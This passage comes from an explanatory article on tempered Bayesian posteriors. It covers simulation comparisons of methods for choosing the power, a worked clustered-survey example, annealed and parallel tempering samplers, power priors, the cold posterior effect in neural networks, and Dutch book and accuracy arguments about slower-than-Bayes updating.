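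They then simulated regressions with four coefficients in which the noise depended on the first predictor. In the most extreme version, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the top 5% of that predictor's values, 0.10 for the middle 90% and 0.01 for the bottom 5%. The table shows averages over 1,000 data sets, with coverage for all four coefficients together.

| Method | Power, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 100 | Power, n = 400 | Coverage, n = 400 |
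|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker's method made the posterior narrower than plain Bayes' rule would, when it should have been wider. This may be partly because the method averages over parameters. If the two instruments had variances of 0.25 and 4, their ideal powers would be 4 and 0.25, and the method would give a single power of about 2.1, their average.

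The choice of method mattered much less when the noise was the same everywhere but had heavy tails. Three of the methods then had coverage of 94% to 97%, and Lyddon, Holmes and Walker's method had 81% to 94%. In both regressions, all the methods gave about equally accurate posterior means.

None of the methods gave good coverage when the logistic regression was badly wrong. Wu and Martin wanted to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. In the worst case, coverage was about 74% with 100 patients and fell to between 23% and 29% with 400. The posterior was centred on the wrong value, and more data only narrowed the intervals around it.

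Replacing log-loss with a count of wrong predictions solved the problem, because the target threshold minimises this count. With the new loss, Syring and Martin's method had coverage of 93% to 97%. SafeBayes chose powers close to 1 and had coverage of only 59% to 83%.

Wu and Martin conclude that the method Martin developed with Syring is the best for coverage. They add that this is unsurprising, since it was designed for coverage, and that nobody has proved that it works in general. They did not test how well the methods predict, which is closer to what SafeBayes is for.

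### How the chosen power changes with the sample size

Ray and colleagues (2026) studied how the chosen power changes with sample size. They simulated a regression with two predictors and an assumed noise variance of 1. In the misspecified version, the model leaves out a third predictor that affects the outcome. They used samples of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times, but ran SafeBayes only 100 times at the largest size because it was slow.

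| Method | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | settles near a constant | settles near a constant |
| Leave-one-out, squared error | settles near a constant | settles near a constant |
| Leave-one-out, log-loss | infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinks as n^(−0.63) | shrinks as n^(−1.04) |
| Single split into 70% training and 30% test data, squared error | infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinks as n^(−0.63) | infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinks as n^(−0.61) |

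They also ran the log-loss version with a simplified approximation to the posterior, and got almost the same results.

The power of roughly 1/n under the wrong model has the same cause as the tiny power in the instrument example. The missing predictor raises the actual noise variance to 2. At a power of 1/n, the whole record counts as one observation, which leaves the posterior wide enough to raise the average forecast variance to about 2. Reliable intervals would require a power of 0.5 at every sample size. At a power of 1/n, the posterior never settles into the usual normal shape, as described in an earlier section.

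The infinite powers come from chance differences between training and test data. Suppose an agent with a standard normal prior estimates an average, and 100 training measurements average 2.0. If the test measurements average 1.9, the best estimate is slightly closer to the prior mean of zero, which requires a power of about 0.19. If they average 2.1, any pull towards zero makes the estimate worse, so the agent chooses an infinite power, which ignores the prior. In a large sample, each case happens about half the time. The finite powers shrink as the sample grows because the training and test averages typically differ by an amount of order 1/√n, and moving the estimate by that amount requires a power of about the same order.

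A user who tunes the power on a single split could therefore get a very wide posterior or one with no width, depending on which observations end up in the test set.

Ray and colleagues checked these patterns on the wages of 28,155 American men in a 1988 census survey. They drew subsamples and fitted three models that predicted log wages from education, experience and ethnicity, two of them with a term left out. SafeBayes mostly selected powers close to 1. Leave-one-out log-loss always selected an infinite power, the single split again gave a mixture, and the 1/n rate never appeared. With subsamples of 5,000, the posterior means were stable under every method, so the choice of power would have mattered little to a user who wanted only the coefficients.

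### A clustered survey, worked by hand

Sometimes the user knows enough about the data to calculate the power directly. Suppose a survey asks 25 people in each of 40 villages a yes-or-no question, and 60% of the 1,000 people say yes. People in the same village tend to agree, with a correlation of 0.125 between any two of their answers, but the model treats all 1,000 answers as independent.

Let v be the variance of one answer, m the number of people per village, ρ the correlation and n the total number of people.

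1. The variance of a village's total is mv from the individual answers plus m(m − 1)ρv from the pairs of neighbours. Together these make mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).
2. The factor in brackets is the design effect, D. Here it is 1 + 24 × 0.125, or 4.
3. The villages are independent of each other, so the survey's overall share of yes answers has a variance of Dv/n.
4. At power α, the posterior variance is about v/(αn). This equals Dv/n when α = 1/D, which is 0.25.

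The 1,000 answers therefore count as 250. Plain Bayes' rule gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 63%, but such intervals contain the true share only 67% of the time. At power 0.25, the interval is about 54% to 66%, and such intervals contain the true share 95% of the time, as they should. The earlier program that saves every flip ten times is the extreme case. It has m = 10 and ρ = 1, so D is 10 and the power is 0.1.

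The right power for the same survey depends on the question. Suppose each village has equal numbers of men and women, and the user wants to know how much men's and women's answers differ. Whatever makes answers within a village similar affects both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. The design effect is then 1 − ρ, or 0.875, and the right power is 1.14. A power of 0.25 would make the interval for this difference more than twice as wide as it should be. Tanaka makes the general point that a single power need not suit every quantity in a model.

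If the user doesn't know the correlation, they can estimate it from the data, provided the method resamples whole villages. Resampling individual people would break up the villages, hide the correlation and lead to a power of about 1. Tanaka gives a version of the two-fit method for clusters. In this survey it amounts to comparing the variation in village totals with the variation expected if people answered independently. With only 40 villages, the estimated design effect would typically be off by about a fifth.

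### Choosing for coverage, prediction or caution

A user who wants reliable intervals should decide which quantity the intervals are for, then use Syring and Martin's method or Tanaka's to find the power for that quantity. The user also has to argue that the posterior is centred in the right place. If it isn't, as in the logistic regression, the user needs a better model or a different loss.

For prediction, a power is defensible if it does well on held-out data under the loss that matters in practice. With a small model and plenty of data, the forecasts hardly depend on the power, so staying at 1 is also reasonable. If the power that minimises held-out log-loss is near 1/n but the one that minimises squared error is not, the model probably assumes too little noise, and correcting that is better than tempering. In Ray and colleagues' misspecified regression, for example, assuming a noise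 variance of 2 would make the model exactly right for the two predictors it includes.

A power chosen for caution is harder to tune, because the data may not reveal the fault the user is worried about. Cross-validation can't detect a slight bias shared by every record, since the held-out records have it too. The power then has to come from outside knowledge, such as the number of copies of each record, a design effect from earlier surveys, or a limit on how many observations the dataset should ever count as. Stating the choice as a sample size, for example "these 10,000 records count as 500", lets other people judge whether it is reasonable.

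It also helps to show the result at several powers. After 70 heads in 100 flips, an agent betting at even odds should back A whether the power is 1 or 0.1. But B's weight is 2 in 10^15 at power 1 and 3% at power 0.1, and that difference should matter a great deal to an agent who would lose a fortune if the coin were B. Such an agent needs a good reason for whichever power it uses.

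## Where is tempering used, and for what?

Many programs temper a posterior only as a step towards computing the ordinary Bayesian one, and not out of caution. Statisticians use powers below 1 to discount an old source of data or to limit their trust in a working model. Researchers who train Bayesian neural networks, however, often get better predictions from powers above 1.

### Reaching the ordinary posterior in steps

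An agent can calculate the posterior exactly with two coins, but usually can't with many unknown parameters. Instead, a program draws a large sample of parameter values to represent the posterior. The simplest method is to draw values from the prior and weight each one by its likelihood. This works badly when the data are informative, because few draws land near the values that fit the data.

Suppose there are ten coins with unknown biases and flat priors, and each lands heads 70 times in 100 flips. About 90 million weighted draws from the prior are then only as informative as one draw from the posterior.

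Annealed sampling raises the power on the likelihood from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step, the program multiplies each draw's weight by its likelihood raised to the increase in power, then moves the draw a few times at random, in a way suited to the new power. In the ten-coin example, going from power 0 to 0.01 reduces the effective sample size to about a third of the number of draws. If each later step multiplies the power by 1.5, the effective sample size stays above half the number of draws throughout, and the program reaches power 1 in about a dozen steps. Sequential samplers also copy draws with high weights and drop those with low weights.

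### Parallel tempering

Another common type of sampler, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), takes a random walk through the parameter values and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If the posterior has several separate peaks, the walk can get stuck on one of them.

Parallel tempering runs several walks at once, one at power 1 and the others at lower powers, where the valleys between peaks are shallower. From time to time, the program proposes that the walk at power 1 swap positions with one at a lower power α. It accepts with probability

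min(1, (likelihood at the other walk's position ÷ likelihood at the power-1 walk's position)^(1−α))

The program always accepts a position that fits better than the current one. If α is 0.25, it accepts a position whose log-likelihood is 4 lower with probability e^(−3), or about 5%. The user keeps only the walk at power 1, which in the long run still visits values in proportion to the ordinary posterior.

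*Making Recursive Bayesian Inference Robust* (Yoo, Würzler Barreto and Hooten, 2026) uses these swaps to repair a method for data that arrive in batches. The original method stores draws from the posterior for the first batch. When the second batch arrives, it proposes stored draws at random and accepts or rejects them according to how well they fit the new data, so it never has to refit the model to the whole record. But if the new batch moves the posterior a long way, few of the stored draws lie where the new posterior has most of its probability.

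The repaired version stores several sets of draws, each at a different power, and swaps draws between them. Yoo and colleagues tested it on 2,250 earthquakes in California, using ten powers from 1 down to 0.14. For the three parameters, it produced 4.6 to 7.3 effectively independent draws per unit of computing time, compared with 0.3 to 1.5 for ordinary MCMC on the full record. On 1,792 measurements of sea surface salinity, the original batch method gave a clearly wrong posterior. The repaired version agreed with ordinary MCMC and took less than a third of the time.

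All of these methods give the same final answer as Bayes' rule. Tempering makes the computation more reliable, but it doesn't make the agent learn more slowly or give it extra protection against a wrong model.

### Computing the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the whole record, averaged over its prior. Statisticians use it to compare models. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the log marginal likelihood is −61.8 (the negative of the Bayesian agent's total log-loss) for the model "the coin is A or B, with equal weights" and −69.3 for the model "the coin is fair", so the data favour the first model by about 1,900 to 1.

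In larger models, averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior fails for the same reason as before. Friel and Pettitt (2008), in *Marginal likelihood estimation via power posteriors*, instead calculate the average by thermodynamic integration. Let z(α) be the denominator of the power posterior, which is the sum of prior weight × likelihood^α over all hypotheses. Then z(0) is 1 and z(1) is the marginal likelihood.

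1. The slope of likelihood^α with respect to α is likelihood^α × log likelihood.
2. The slope of log z(α) is therefore the sum of prior weight × likelihood^α × log likelihood, divided by z(α).
3. Prior weight × likelihood^α ÷ z(α) is the hypothesis's weight in the power posterior. The slope is therefore the average log-likelihood under the power posterior at α.
4. Adding up the slope from 0 to 1 gives log z(1) − log z(0), and log z(0) is zero.

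The result is

log marginal likelihood = integral from α = 0 to 1 of (average log-likelihood under the power posterior at α)

For coins A and B, the average log-likelihood is −78.0 at power 0, −62.2 at power 0.1 and −61.1 at powers 0.5 and 1. Nearly all the change happens at low powers, so it helps to put most of the evaluation points there. Joining the averages at eleven evenly spaced powers with straight lines gives −62.05, while using the cubes of those powers gives −61.83, much closer to the exact value of −61.78.

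### Discounting an old trial

Medical researchers often have results from an earlier trial of the same treatment. Ignoring them wastes information, but counting them in full assumes that nothing has changed. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen's power prior, from 2000, is a compromise that tempers only the old data:

prior for the new trial ∝ original prior × (likelihood of the old data)^α

The new data then count in full. Suppose 60 of 100 patients improved under the standard treatment in an old trial, and 25 of 50 improved in a new one. At power 0.3, the old trial counts as 30 patients, of whom 18 improved. With a flat original prior, the estimated improvement rate is 53.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The estimate would be 50.0% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points if the researchers ignored the old trial, and 56.6% with a standard deviation of 4.0 points if they counted it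 in full.

The best power depends on how much the two groups of patients really differ. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the pooled rate, in percentage points, when the true rate in the new trial is 50%.

| True rate in the old trial | Old trial ignored | Power 0.3 | Old trial in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| 70% | 7.1 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

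A power of 0.3 is the best of the three if the rates differ by 10 points, but it is too high if they differ by 20.

The researchers could try to learn the power from the new trial. They would first have to rescale the power prior so that it sums to one at every power, because otherwise the calculation favours low powers whatever the data, as the previous section explained. To do this they need the constant z(α) for the old data, which they can compute by thermodynamic integration. But the new trial provides little information about the power. The probability of exactly 25 improvements among 50 patients is 2% if the old trial is ignored, and about 5% at both power 0.3 and power 1. A single pair of trials is in effect one observation of how much trials differ, so the researchers have to choose the power mainly from what they know about the patients and the hospitals.

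### Searching with an overconfident model

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best setting, such as the composition of an alloy, when each test is expensive. After each test, a program updates a model of how the result depends on the setting, and uses it to choose the next test. The model is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves.

An overconfident model does more harm here than in ordinary forecasting, because the program chooses which data to collect. If it stops testing a promising region too early, it never collects the evidence that would change its forecast.

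In *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, Li and Luo (2026) temper the model's likelihood and adjust the power after each test, using a formula adapted from Holmes and Walker's. If the model has almost no uncertainty about the curve but its squared errors average four times the estimated noise variance, the power falls to about 0.5. When the errors match the size the model predicts, the power returns to 1.

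A comparison of tempered and ordinary updating covered 61 test problems, four kinds of noise and three rules for choosing the next point to test. Tempering won on more problems than it lost in nine of the twelve combinations of noise and rule, tied in one and lost in two. Overall, it won 386 comparisons and lost 302. The clearest result was 39 wins to 17, for normal noise and the standard "expected improvement" rule. Its p-value of 0.005 is weaker evidence than it seems, because this was the best of twelve results.

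Li and Luo also simulated a search for the most magnetic alloy of iron, gallium and palladium, using a curve fitted to 278 real measurements. The table shows the best magnetic reading found up to the last recorded step, averaged over ten runs.

| Rule for choosing the next alloy | Power 1 | Tempered |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 5.39 | 6.26 |
| Expected improvement | 6.21 | 7.26 |
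| Expected squared improvement | 7.44 | 6.77 |
| Max-value entropy search | 6.54 | 6.11 |

Tempering helped the two rules that explore least and hurt the two that explore more. The paper's text describes a marginal gain for entropy search, but its figures show a loss. The best average came from ordinary updating with a rule that explores more, so a user who wants more exploration can change the rule instead of tempering the posterior.

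Li and Luo's regret bound also suggests a trade-off. As the power falls, one part of the bound shrinks because noise distorts the program's estimates less, but another part can come to dominate because the program learns the curve too slowly. The bound assumes a fixed power, while the experiments used an adjustable one.

### Tracking a hidden state

A Bayes filter estimates a changing quantity that can't be observed directly, such as a robot's position, from noisy measurements and a model of how it changes. The model is often learned from limited data and therefore partly wrong. *Tempering the Bayes Filter towards Improved Model-Based Estimation* (van Zutphen, Herceg and colleagues, 2025) adds three exponents to the filter, one each for the measurements, the whole posterior over possible paths, and the final belief about the current position.

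They tested the filter on a simulated object that starts at either end of a row of 39 cells and moves to a home cell in the middle. From one end it moves steadily, one cell at a time, while from the other it moves at random. The measurement error has a standard deviation of about five cells. The program learned its model from between 39 and 1,000 recorded paths and chose the powers by cross-validation on the same records.

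With the fewest paths, the model was too poor for tempering to help. Tempering helped most with small to medium records, and the advantage shrank as more data improved the model. This agrees with the paper's theory, in which the ordinary filter is best when the model is exactly right.

The tuned filter was not more cautious overall, however. In the example that van Zutphen and colleagues examined most closely, the power on the measurements fell below 1. (They interpret this as giving the measurements more influence relative to the model, but their formula implies less influence.) The other two powers had a product above 1, which made the final belief sharper. This probably helped because a model learned from few paths gives too much probability to moves that never happen, and sharpening the belief partly corrects this.

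### Estimating the effect of a policy

To estimate a policy's effect, researchers must predict what would have happened without it. Alexopoulos and Demiris do this with a model in which a few hidden trends affect all regions to different degrees. They choose the tempering power by hiding some outcomes from regions where the policy never applied. The true effect there is zero, so they can check which power recovers it best.

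In one simulation, the model left out a factor that affected both treatment and outcome, and the best power fell as that factor grew stronger. The lower power widened the posterior and moved the estimate towards the true effect. But a lower power always moves the estimate towards the prior, so it reduces the error only if the prior lies on the same side of the estimate as the true effect.

Their three real applications led to different powers.

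| Policy | Data | Chosen power |
|---|---|---|
| California's tobacco programme | 39 states, 31 years | 0.5 |
| French subsidies for depressed areas | 148 areas, 20 years | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Greek checks on fuel receipts | 1,399 petrol stations, 53 weeks | 1.3 overall |

Only the California data called for slower learning overall, although some Greek districts also had powers below 1.

Alexopoulos and Demiris compared their method with matrix completion, a standard alternative. For the French data, their intervals scored 65% better for firms opening, 11% better for firms closing and 63% better for employment, on a measure that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. But their point estimates were less accurate than those from matrix completion for firms opening and closing. These comparisons don't show how much tempering contributed, because the two methods also differ in other ways.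 A comparison with the same model at power 1 would be more informative.

### Neural networks that prefer powers above 1

In a Bayesian neural network, each hypothesis is a complete setting of the network's weights (here its adjustable numbers, not the probabilities of hypotheses), and the network forecasts by averaging over many settings. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that at temperature 1 these forecasts were often worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Raising the whole posterior to a power well above 1 made the forecasts much better, as in their main example, a 20-layer network that classified small photographs. The paper called this improvement the cold posterior effect and asked why anyone should want accurate approximations to a posterior that predicts badly.

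Researchers have since proposed several explanations. Laurence Aitchison proposed one based on how people choose the pictures. Suppose a network gives a picture a 70% chance of the label "cat", and the dataset keeps only pictures on which three independent labellers agree. The probability that all three choose "cat" is 0.7³, or about 34%. Each stored label then represents three matching labels, so the likelihood should be raised to the power of 3. If this explanation is right, the cold posterior corrects an error in the likelihood.

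Another explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of each picture to the training data. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found that cold posteriors were not needed for near-optimal performance and sometimes hurt it, and that the effect was largely an artefact of augmentation. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) report that the effect nearly disappears without augmentation, including in all of Wenzel and colleagues' examples.

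But this does not show how augmentation causes the effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built networks with a proper likelihood for augmented images. The effect persisted, so it can't come only from an error that augmentation introduces into the likelihood.

A poor prior may also cause the effect. Most networks use a normal prior on each internal weight, which encodes little information about the forecasts the network should make. Priors with heavier tails reduce the effect in some networks, but not in image networks trained with augmentation. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci and colleagues (2021) reproduced the effect with any one of curated labels, augmentation or a poor prior, which suggests it may have no single cause.

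Yijie Zhang and others argued in 2024 that the common factor is underfitting. In their account, a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if it makes the posterior fit the data too loosely. A higher power then helps because it makes the network fit the data more closely.

Konstantinos Pitas and Julyan Arbel object to treating temperature simply as a repair for a bad prior or likelihood. In *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, they point out that researchers judge these networks by their performance on new data, which the Bayesian posterior is not designed to optimise, so there is no general reason to expect the best power to be 1. In their experiments, the coldest temperature often gave the best accuracy, and in those cases averaging over many settings of the network did not improve accuracy. Their objection is reasonable for any one dataset, but if the prior and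 likelihood were both right, the exact Bayesian forecast would have the lowest expected log-loss, so a large and repeated improvement from cooling still needs an explanation.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), a review, concluded that the effect was still not completely explained.

### When the approximation causes the effect

Neural networks are usually too large for exact Bayesian updating. A common shortcut, mean-field variational inference, looks for the distribution closest to the posterior among those in which all parameters are independent. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shortcut can produce a cold posterior effect even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right.

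A regression with two predictors that are always equal shows how. The data constrain the sum of the two coefficients but not their difference. Suppose there are 100 observations in which both predictors are 1 or both are −1, the noise variance is 1, and each coefficient has a standard normal prior. The table gives the variance of the predicted average outcome.

| Predictor values | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation | Temperature that corrects it |
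|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in the data | 0.010 | 0.020 | about 0.5 |
| (1, −1), unlike the data | 2.0 | 0.020 | about 100 |

The approximation is too uncertain on familiar inputs, and raising the whole posterior to the power 2 corrects this. With 50 identical predictors instead of two, the variance would be about 50 times too large. The approximation is also far too confident on unfamiliar inputs, which only a very warm posterior would correct. Odgers and colleagues prove that the excess variance on familiar inputs, when averaged over the training data, is a general feature of mean-field linear regression with equal prior variances. In that setting, cooling brings the forecasts closer to those of exact Bayes at power 1, so its success is not evidence against Bayes' rule.

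In wide networks, the same shortcut can fail more severely. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) studies a simple linear network with one hidden layer of M units. As M grows, the best mean-field approximation returns to the prior, as if there were no data. Raising the likelihood alone to a high enough power prevents this, but no single power recovers both the average and the variance of the exact posterior's forecast. The average requires a power of order √M and the variance a power of order M, which for 10,000 units are of the order of 100 and 10,000. At the higher power, the average forecast becomes the least-squares fit, which ignores the prior.

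### Cold posteriors in a program that explores

The benefits of a warm posterior should be easier to find in reinforcement learning, because learning by trial and error requires tracking what is still uncertain. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the total future reward from each possible action. A Bayesian version can explore by drawing one network from its posterior, acting on that network's estimates for a while, and then drawing another.

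van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, tested this at temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on simplified Atari games, with 50 runs for each setting. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on the game for which they had tuned the program at temperature 1. Temperature 0, which uses only the best-fitting networks, also did better on a puzzle designed to require exploration. They used no data augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain the result.

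The prior explained part of it. After ordinary training, the networks' weights had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Replacing the normal prior with a heavier-tailed Laplace prior improved the scores at temperature 1. A prior learned from networks trained on other tasks improved them further and almost closed the gap in three games. Neither change helped the program much at temperature 0.

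The likelihood was also wrong, because the program assumed that its prediction errors were normally distributed, and statistical tests rejected this for every task. When van der Vaart and colleagues fitted the error distribution separately for each game, temperature 1 beat temperature 0 in every game except one, in which the program learned nothing. But both temperatures scored well below the versions with only a better prior, probably because the more accurate likelihood had a sharp peak that made training difficult. Better assumptions can therefore remove a cold posterior without producing a better program.

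### What cold posteriors mean for protection

The cold posterior effect is good evidence against using a power below 1 as a general safeguard. Lowering the power helps when the posterior is too confident, but it makes forecasts worse when a poor prior or a crude approximation has already made the posterior too uncertain.

The classification experiments provide much less evidence on how to avoid ruling out hypotheses that are currently losing. They mostly score predictions on new data from the same source as the training data, where a sharp posterior is unlikely to do harm. They don't measure how quickly a network recovers after the world changes, or what happens when a neglected hypothesis turns out to be right. The closest evidence on unfamiliar cases comes from Odgers and colleagues' regressions, where the warm posterior did better.

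## Is it rational to learn more slowly than Bayes' rule says?

Philosophers call updating by Bayes' rule conditionalisation, and two of the main arguments for it count against tempering. One is that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent who plans to update in any other way. The other is that such an agent should expect, by its own current beliefs, to end up less accurate than if it conditionalised. Both arguments are strong if the agent believes that one of its hypotheses is true, but much weaker if it thinks they are all false, which is a common reason for tempering.

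### A certain loss

Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and announces that it will update on the next flip with the likelihood raised to the power 0.5. A head would then raise A's weight to 60.4%, instead of the 70% given by Bayes' rule. A bookmaker who knows this sells tickets that pay $100 if the coin is of type A. David Lewis devised this Dutch book argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The bets below follow the pattern of an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

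1. Before the flip, the agent agrees to buy a ticket for $70 if the coin lands heads. This price is fair by its own beliefs, because it gives "type A and heads" a probability of 35% and heads a probability of 50%, and 35/50 is 70%.
2. The agent also bets $4.78 on heads at even odds, which is fair because it forecasts heads with 50% probability.
3. If the coin lands heads, the agent's weight on A becomes 60.4%, so it is willing to sell the ticket back for $60.44.

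The agent loses $4.78 whichever way the coin lands. After a head, it loses $9.56 on the ticket and wins $4.78 on the flip. After a tail, there is no ticket and it loses $4.78 on the flip. Nobody needs to find out which coin it was. At power 0.1, the agent would lose $8.94 by the same method. An agent who follows Bayes' rule would sell the ticket back for $70, so the bookmaker would gain nothing.

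A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) gives the general theorem that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any rule that fixes one response to each possible observation, unless the rule is conditionalisation.

A real agent could refuse to bet, but its valuations would still be inconsistent. It values the ticket at $70 on the supposition that the coin lands heads, but at $60.44 once it learns that the coin has landed heads, even though it has learned nothing else.

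### What the bets do not rule out

The theorem applies to updating rules rather than single updates. Pettigrew describes a forecaster who is about to learn whether a hurricane hit Florida. If it did, Bayes' rule would give Panama City a probability of 75%, but the forecaster's rule allows either 70% or 80%. No bookmaker can be sure of winning against this rule, because the forecaster's original beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs it allows. For the same reason, an agent whose rule allows either 60.4% or 79.6% for A after a head is safe from a sure loss, provided the rule treats tails the same way. The Dutch book argument therefore counts against a rule that always updates slowly, but not against a single slow update.

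The argument also assumes that the agent becomes certain of what it observed. Richard Jeffrey rejected certainty as a general requirement. If the agent glimpses the coin in poor light and is only 76% sure that it landed heads, Jeffrey's rule takes a weighted average of the Bayesian answers for heads and tails, 76% × 70% + 24% × 30%, which gives A a weight of 60.4%. Updating at power 0.5 gives the same weight, but here the agent has good reason for it. According to Pettigrew, even philosophers who reject one of the standard assumptions about evidence accept that these assumptions hold in some important cases, such as reading a digital scale.

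A different objection is that similar bets support Reflection, a principle that many philosophers reject. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses this principle, which says roughly that an agent's current beliefs should match the beliefs it expects to have later. Somebody who knows that a drug will soon convince them that they can fly should not believe it now, yet a bookmaker could exploit the difference. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate good arguments of this kind from bad ones, but the paper argues that the test demands too much. So it is risky to treat a guaranteed loss as proof of irrationality without asking what causes it. The agent at power 0.5 loses because of its own announced rule, so this objection does little to defend it.

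### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove without appealing to bets that, under certain conditions, conditionalisation is the only rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. Epistemic utility measures how good an agent's beliefs are as beliefs, and accuracy is the usual example. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a short proof that requires a proper measure, such as log-loss or squared error. Under a proper measure, an agent always expects its own beliefs to score better than any others.

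1. Consider only the cases in which the coin lands heads. Within those cases, the agent's current beliefs give A a probability of 70%.
2. Because the measure is proper, those beliefs expect 70% to score better than any other weight, including 60.4%.
3. The same reasoning applies to tails. Averaging over both outcomes, the agent expects conditionalisation to score best.

After one flip, the agent's expected log-loss on which of the two coins was flipped is 0.611 under Bayes' rule, 0.631 at power 0.5, and 0.693 if the agent learns nothing.

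An agent might reply that a rule with a worse expected score can still turn out better. In *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Briggs and Pettigrew argue for a stronger result, that if an agent violates conditionalisation, some other combination of prior and posterior beliefs is more accurate whatever happens.

In the two-coin example, there are four possible combinations of coin and outcome, and we can add up the agent's squared errors on them before and after the flip. At power 0.5, the total is 0.903 if the outcome matches the coin's bias (a head from A or a tail from B) and 1.720 if it does not. A Bayesian who thinks that type A lands heads 63.5% of the time and type B 36.5% has lower totals in both cases, 0.900 and 1.710. The tempered agent can therefore become consistent either by learning faster or by making its hypotheses less extreme.

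### When the agent believes none of the hypotheses

Both arguments evaluate an update using the agent's own prior and likelihoods. The price of $70 is fair only if the agent believes that a type-A coin lands heads 70% of the time and that the coin is either A or B. If the agent thinks both hypotheses are false, a ticket that pays only if A is exactly true is worthless to it, before and after the flip.

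Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, argues more generally that the standard accuracy and Dutch book arguments work only if the likelihood and the prior form a joint probability distribution. They therefore do not carry over to other measures of how strongly evidence favours a hypothesis, such as a tempered likelihood. At power 0.5, A's tempered likelihoods for heads and tails add up to 1.384, so they are not probabilities.

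Defenders of strict conditionalisation can reply that the agent should list every hypothesis it really considers possible. Suppose it considers every bias of the coin equally likely and wants to know whether A or B is closer to the truth in KL divergence. A is closer whenever the bias is above 50%. After one head, ordinary Bayesian updating on the longer list gives a 75% probability that A is closer, which is more than the 70% it gives A on the short list. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the probability that B is closer is about 3 in 100,000, whereas the short list gives B a probability of 2 in 10^15.

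The agent would need a power of 1.3 after one flip and about 0.31 after 100 to get the same answers from the short list. This partly supports the defenders of tempering, since an agent who doubts both hypotheses should be much less certain after many flips than it would be if it applied Bayes' rule to the short list. But no fixed power gives the right answer for every number of flips, and the agent found the right answers by conditionalising.

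Most problems are harder than a coin toss, where every possible bias is easy to list. Jewson notes that a prior consists of infinitely many probability statements, more than anyone has time to work out in a real analysis. It is also hard to model correctly how the data arose, especially when there are many variables or the data do not come from an experiment. More flexible models can help, but they may be harder to interpret or compute, and even very complex models can be wrong.

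Another suggestion, from Abner Shimony, is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true. But "neither A nor B" gives no probability for heads, so the agent has to invent a likelihood to apply Bayes' rule to it.

When an agent cannot write down a credible list of hypotheses, applying Bayes' rule to the short list also needs a justification. Bissiri and colleagues quote Michael Goldstein's 1981 comment that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case". The standard arguments support neither Bayes' rule nor the slower update here, so neither is the default.

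### Agreement between one step and two

Bissiri and colleagues justify an update in a way that still works when every hypothesis is false. As an earlier section explained, they require the agent to reach the same weights whether it updates on two observations together or one after the other. Let ψ be a rule that takes a hypothesis's loss and the old weights and returns the new weights. The requirement is

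ψ(loss on x₂, ψ(loss on x₁, prior)) = ψ(loss on x₁ + loss on x₂, prior)

Any fixed power satisfies this, even 0.01, so the requirement restricts the form of the update but not its speed.

Bissiri and colleagues point out that an agent can set the power with a single judgement about how far some possible data should shift the odds between two hypotheses. For example, an agent who decides that one head should raise the probability of A from 50% to 60.4% has chosen a power of 0.5.

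Soft-Bayes and exponential forgetting fail the requirement because the order of the flips affects their weights. Fixed share also fails if we look only at the weights for the current coin, although it is exact Bayesian updating over sequences of coins. An agent who thinks somebody may swap the coin should take the order of the flips into account, so violating the requirement is not always a fault.

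Satisfying it does not prevent a Dutch book either. The agent who lost $4.78 was using a fixed power. It could have avoided the loss by valuing the ticket from the start at $60.44 conditional on the coin landing heads. To be consistent, it would then also have to believe that a type-A coin lands heads 60.4% of the time, which contradicts the definition of A as a 70% coin. There is no contradiction if "A" means only "A is closer to the truth than B".

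Vassend objects that if the weights are not probabilities that the hypotheses are true, it is unclear why the agent should use them to calculate an expected loss, as Bissiri and colleagues do. Their proof that the penalty must be the KL divergence also considers only one family of penalties, and Vassend sees no good philosophical reason for that restriction.

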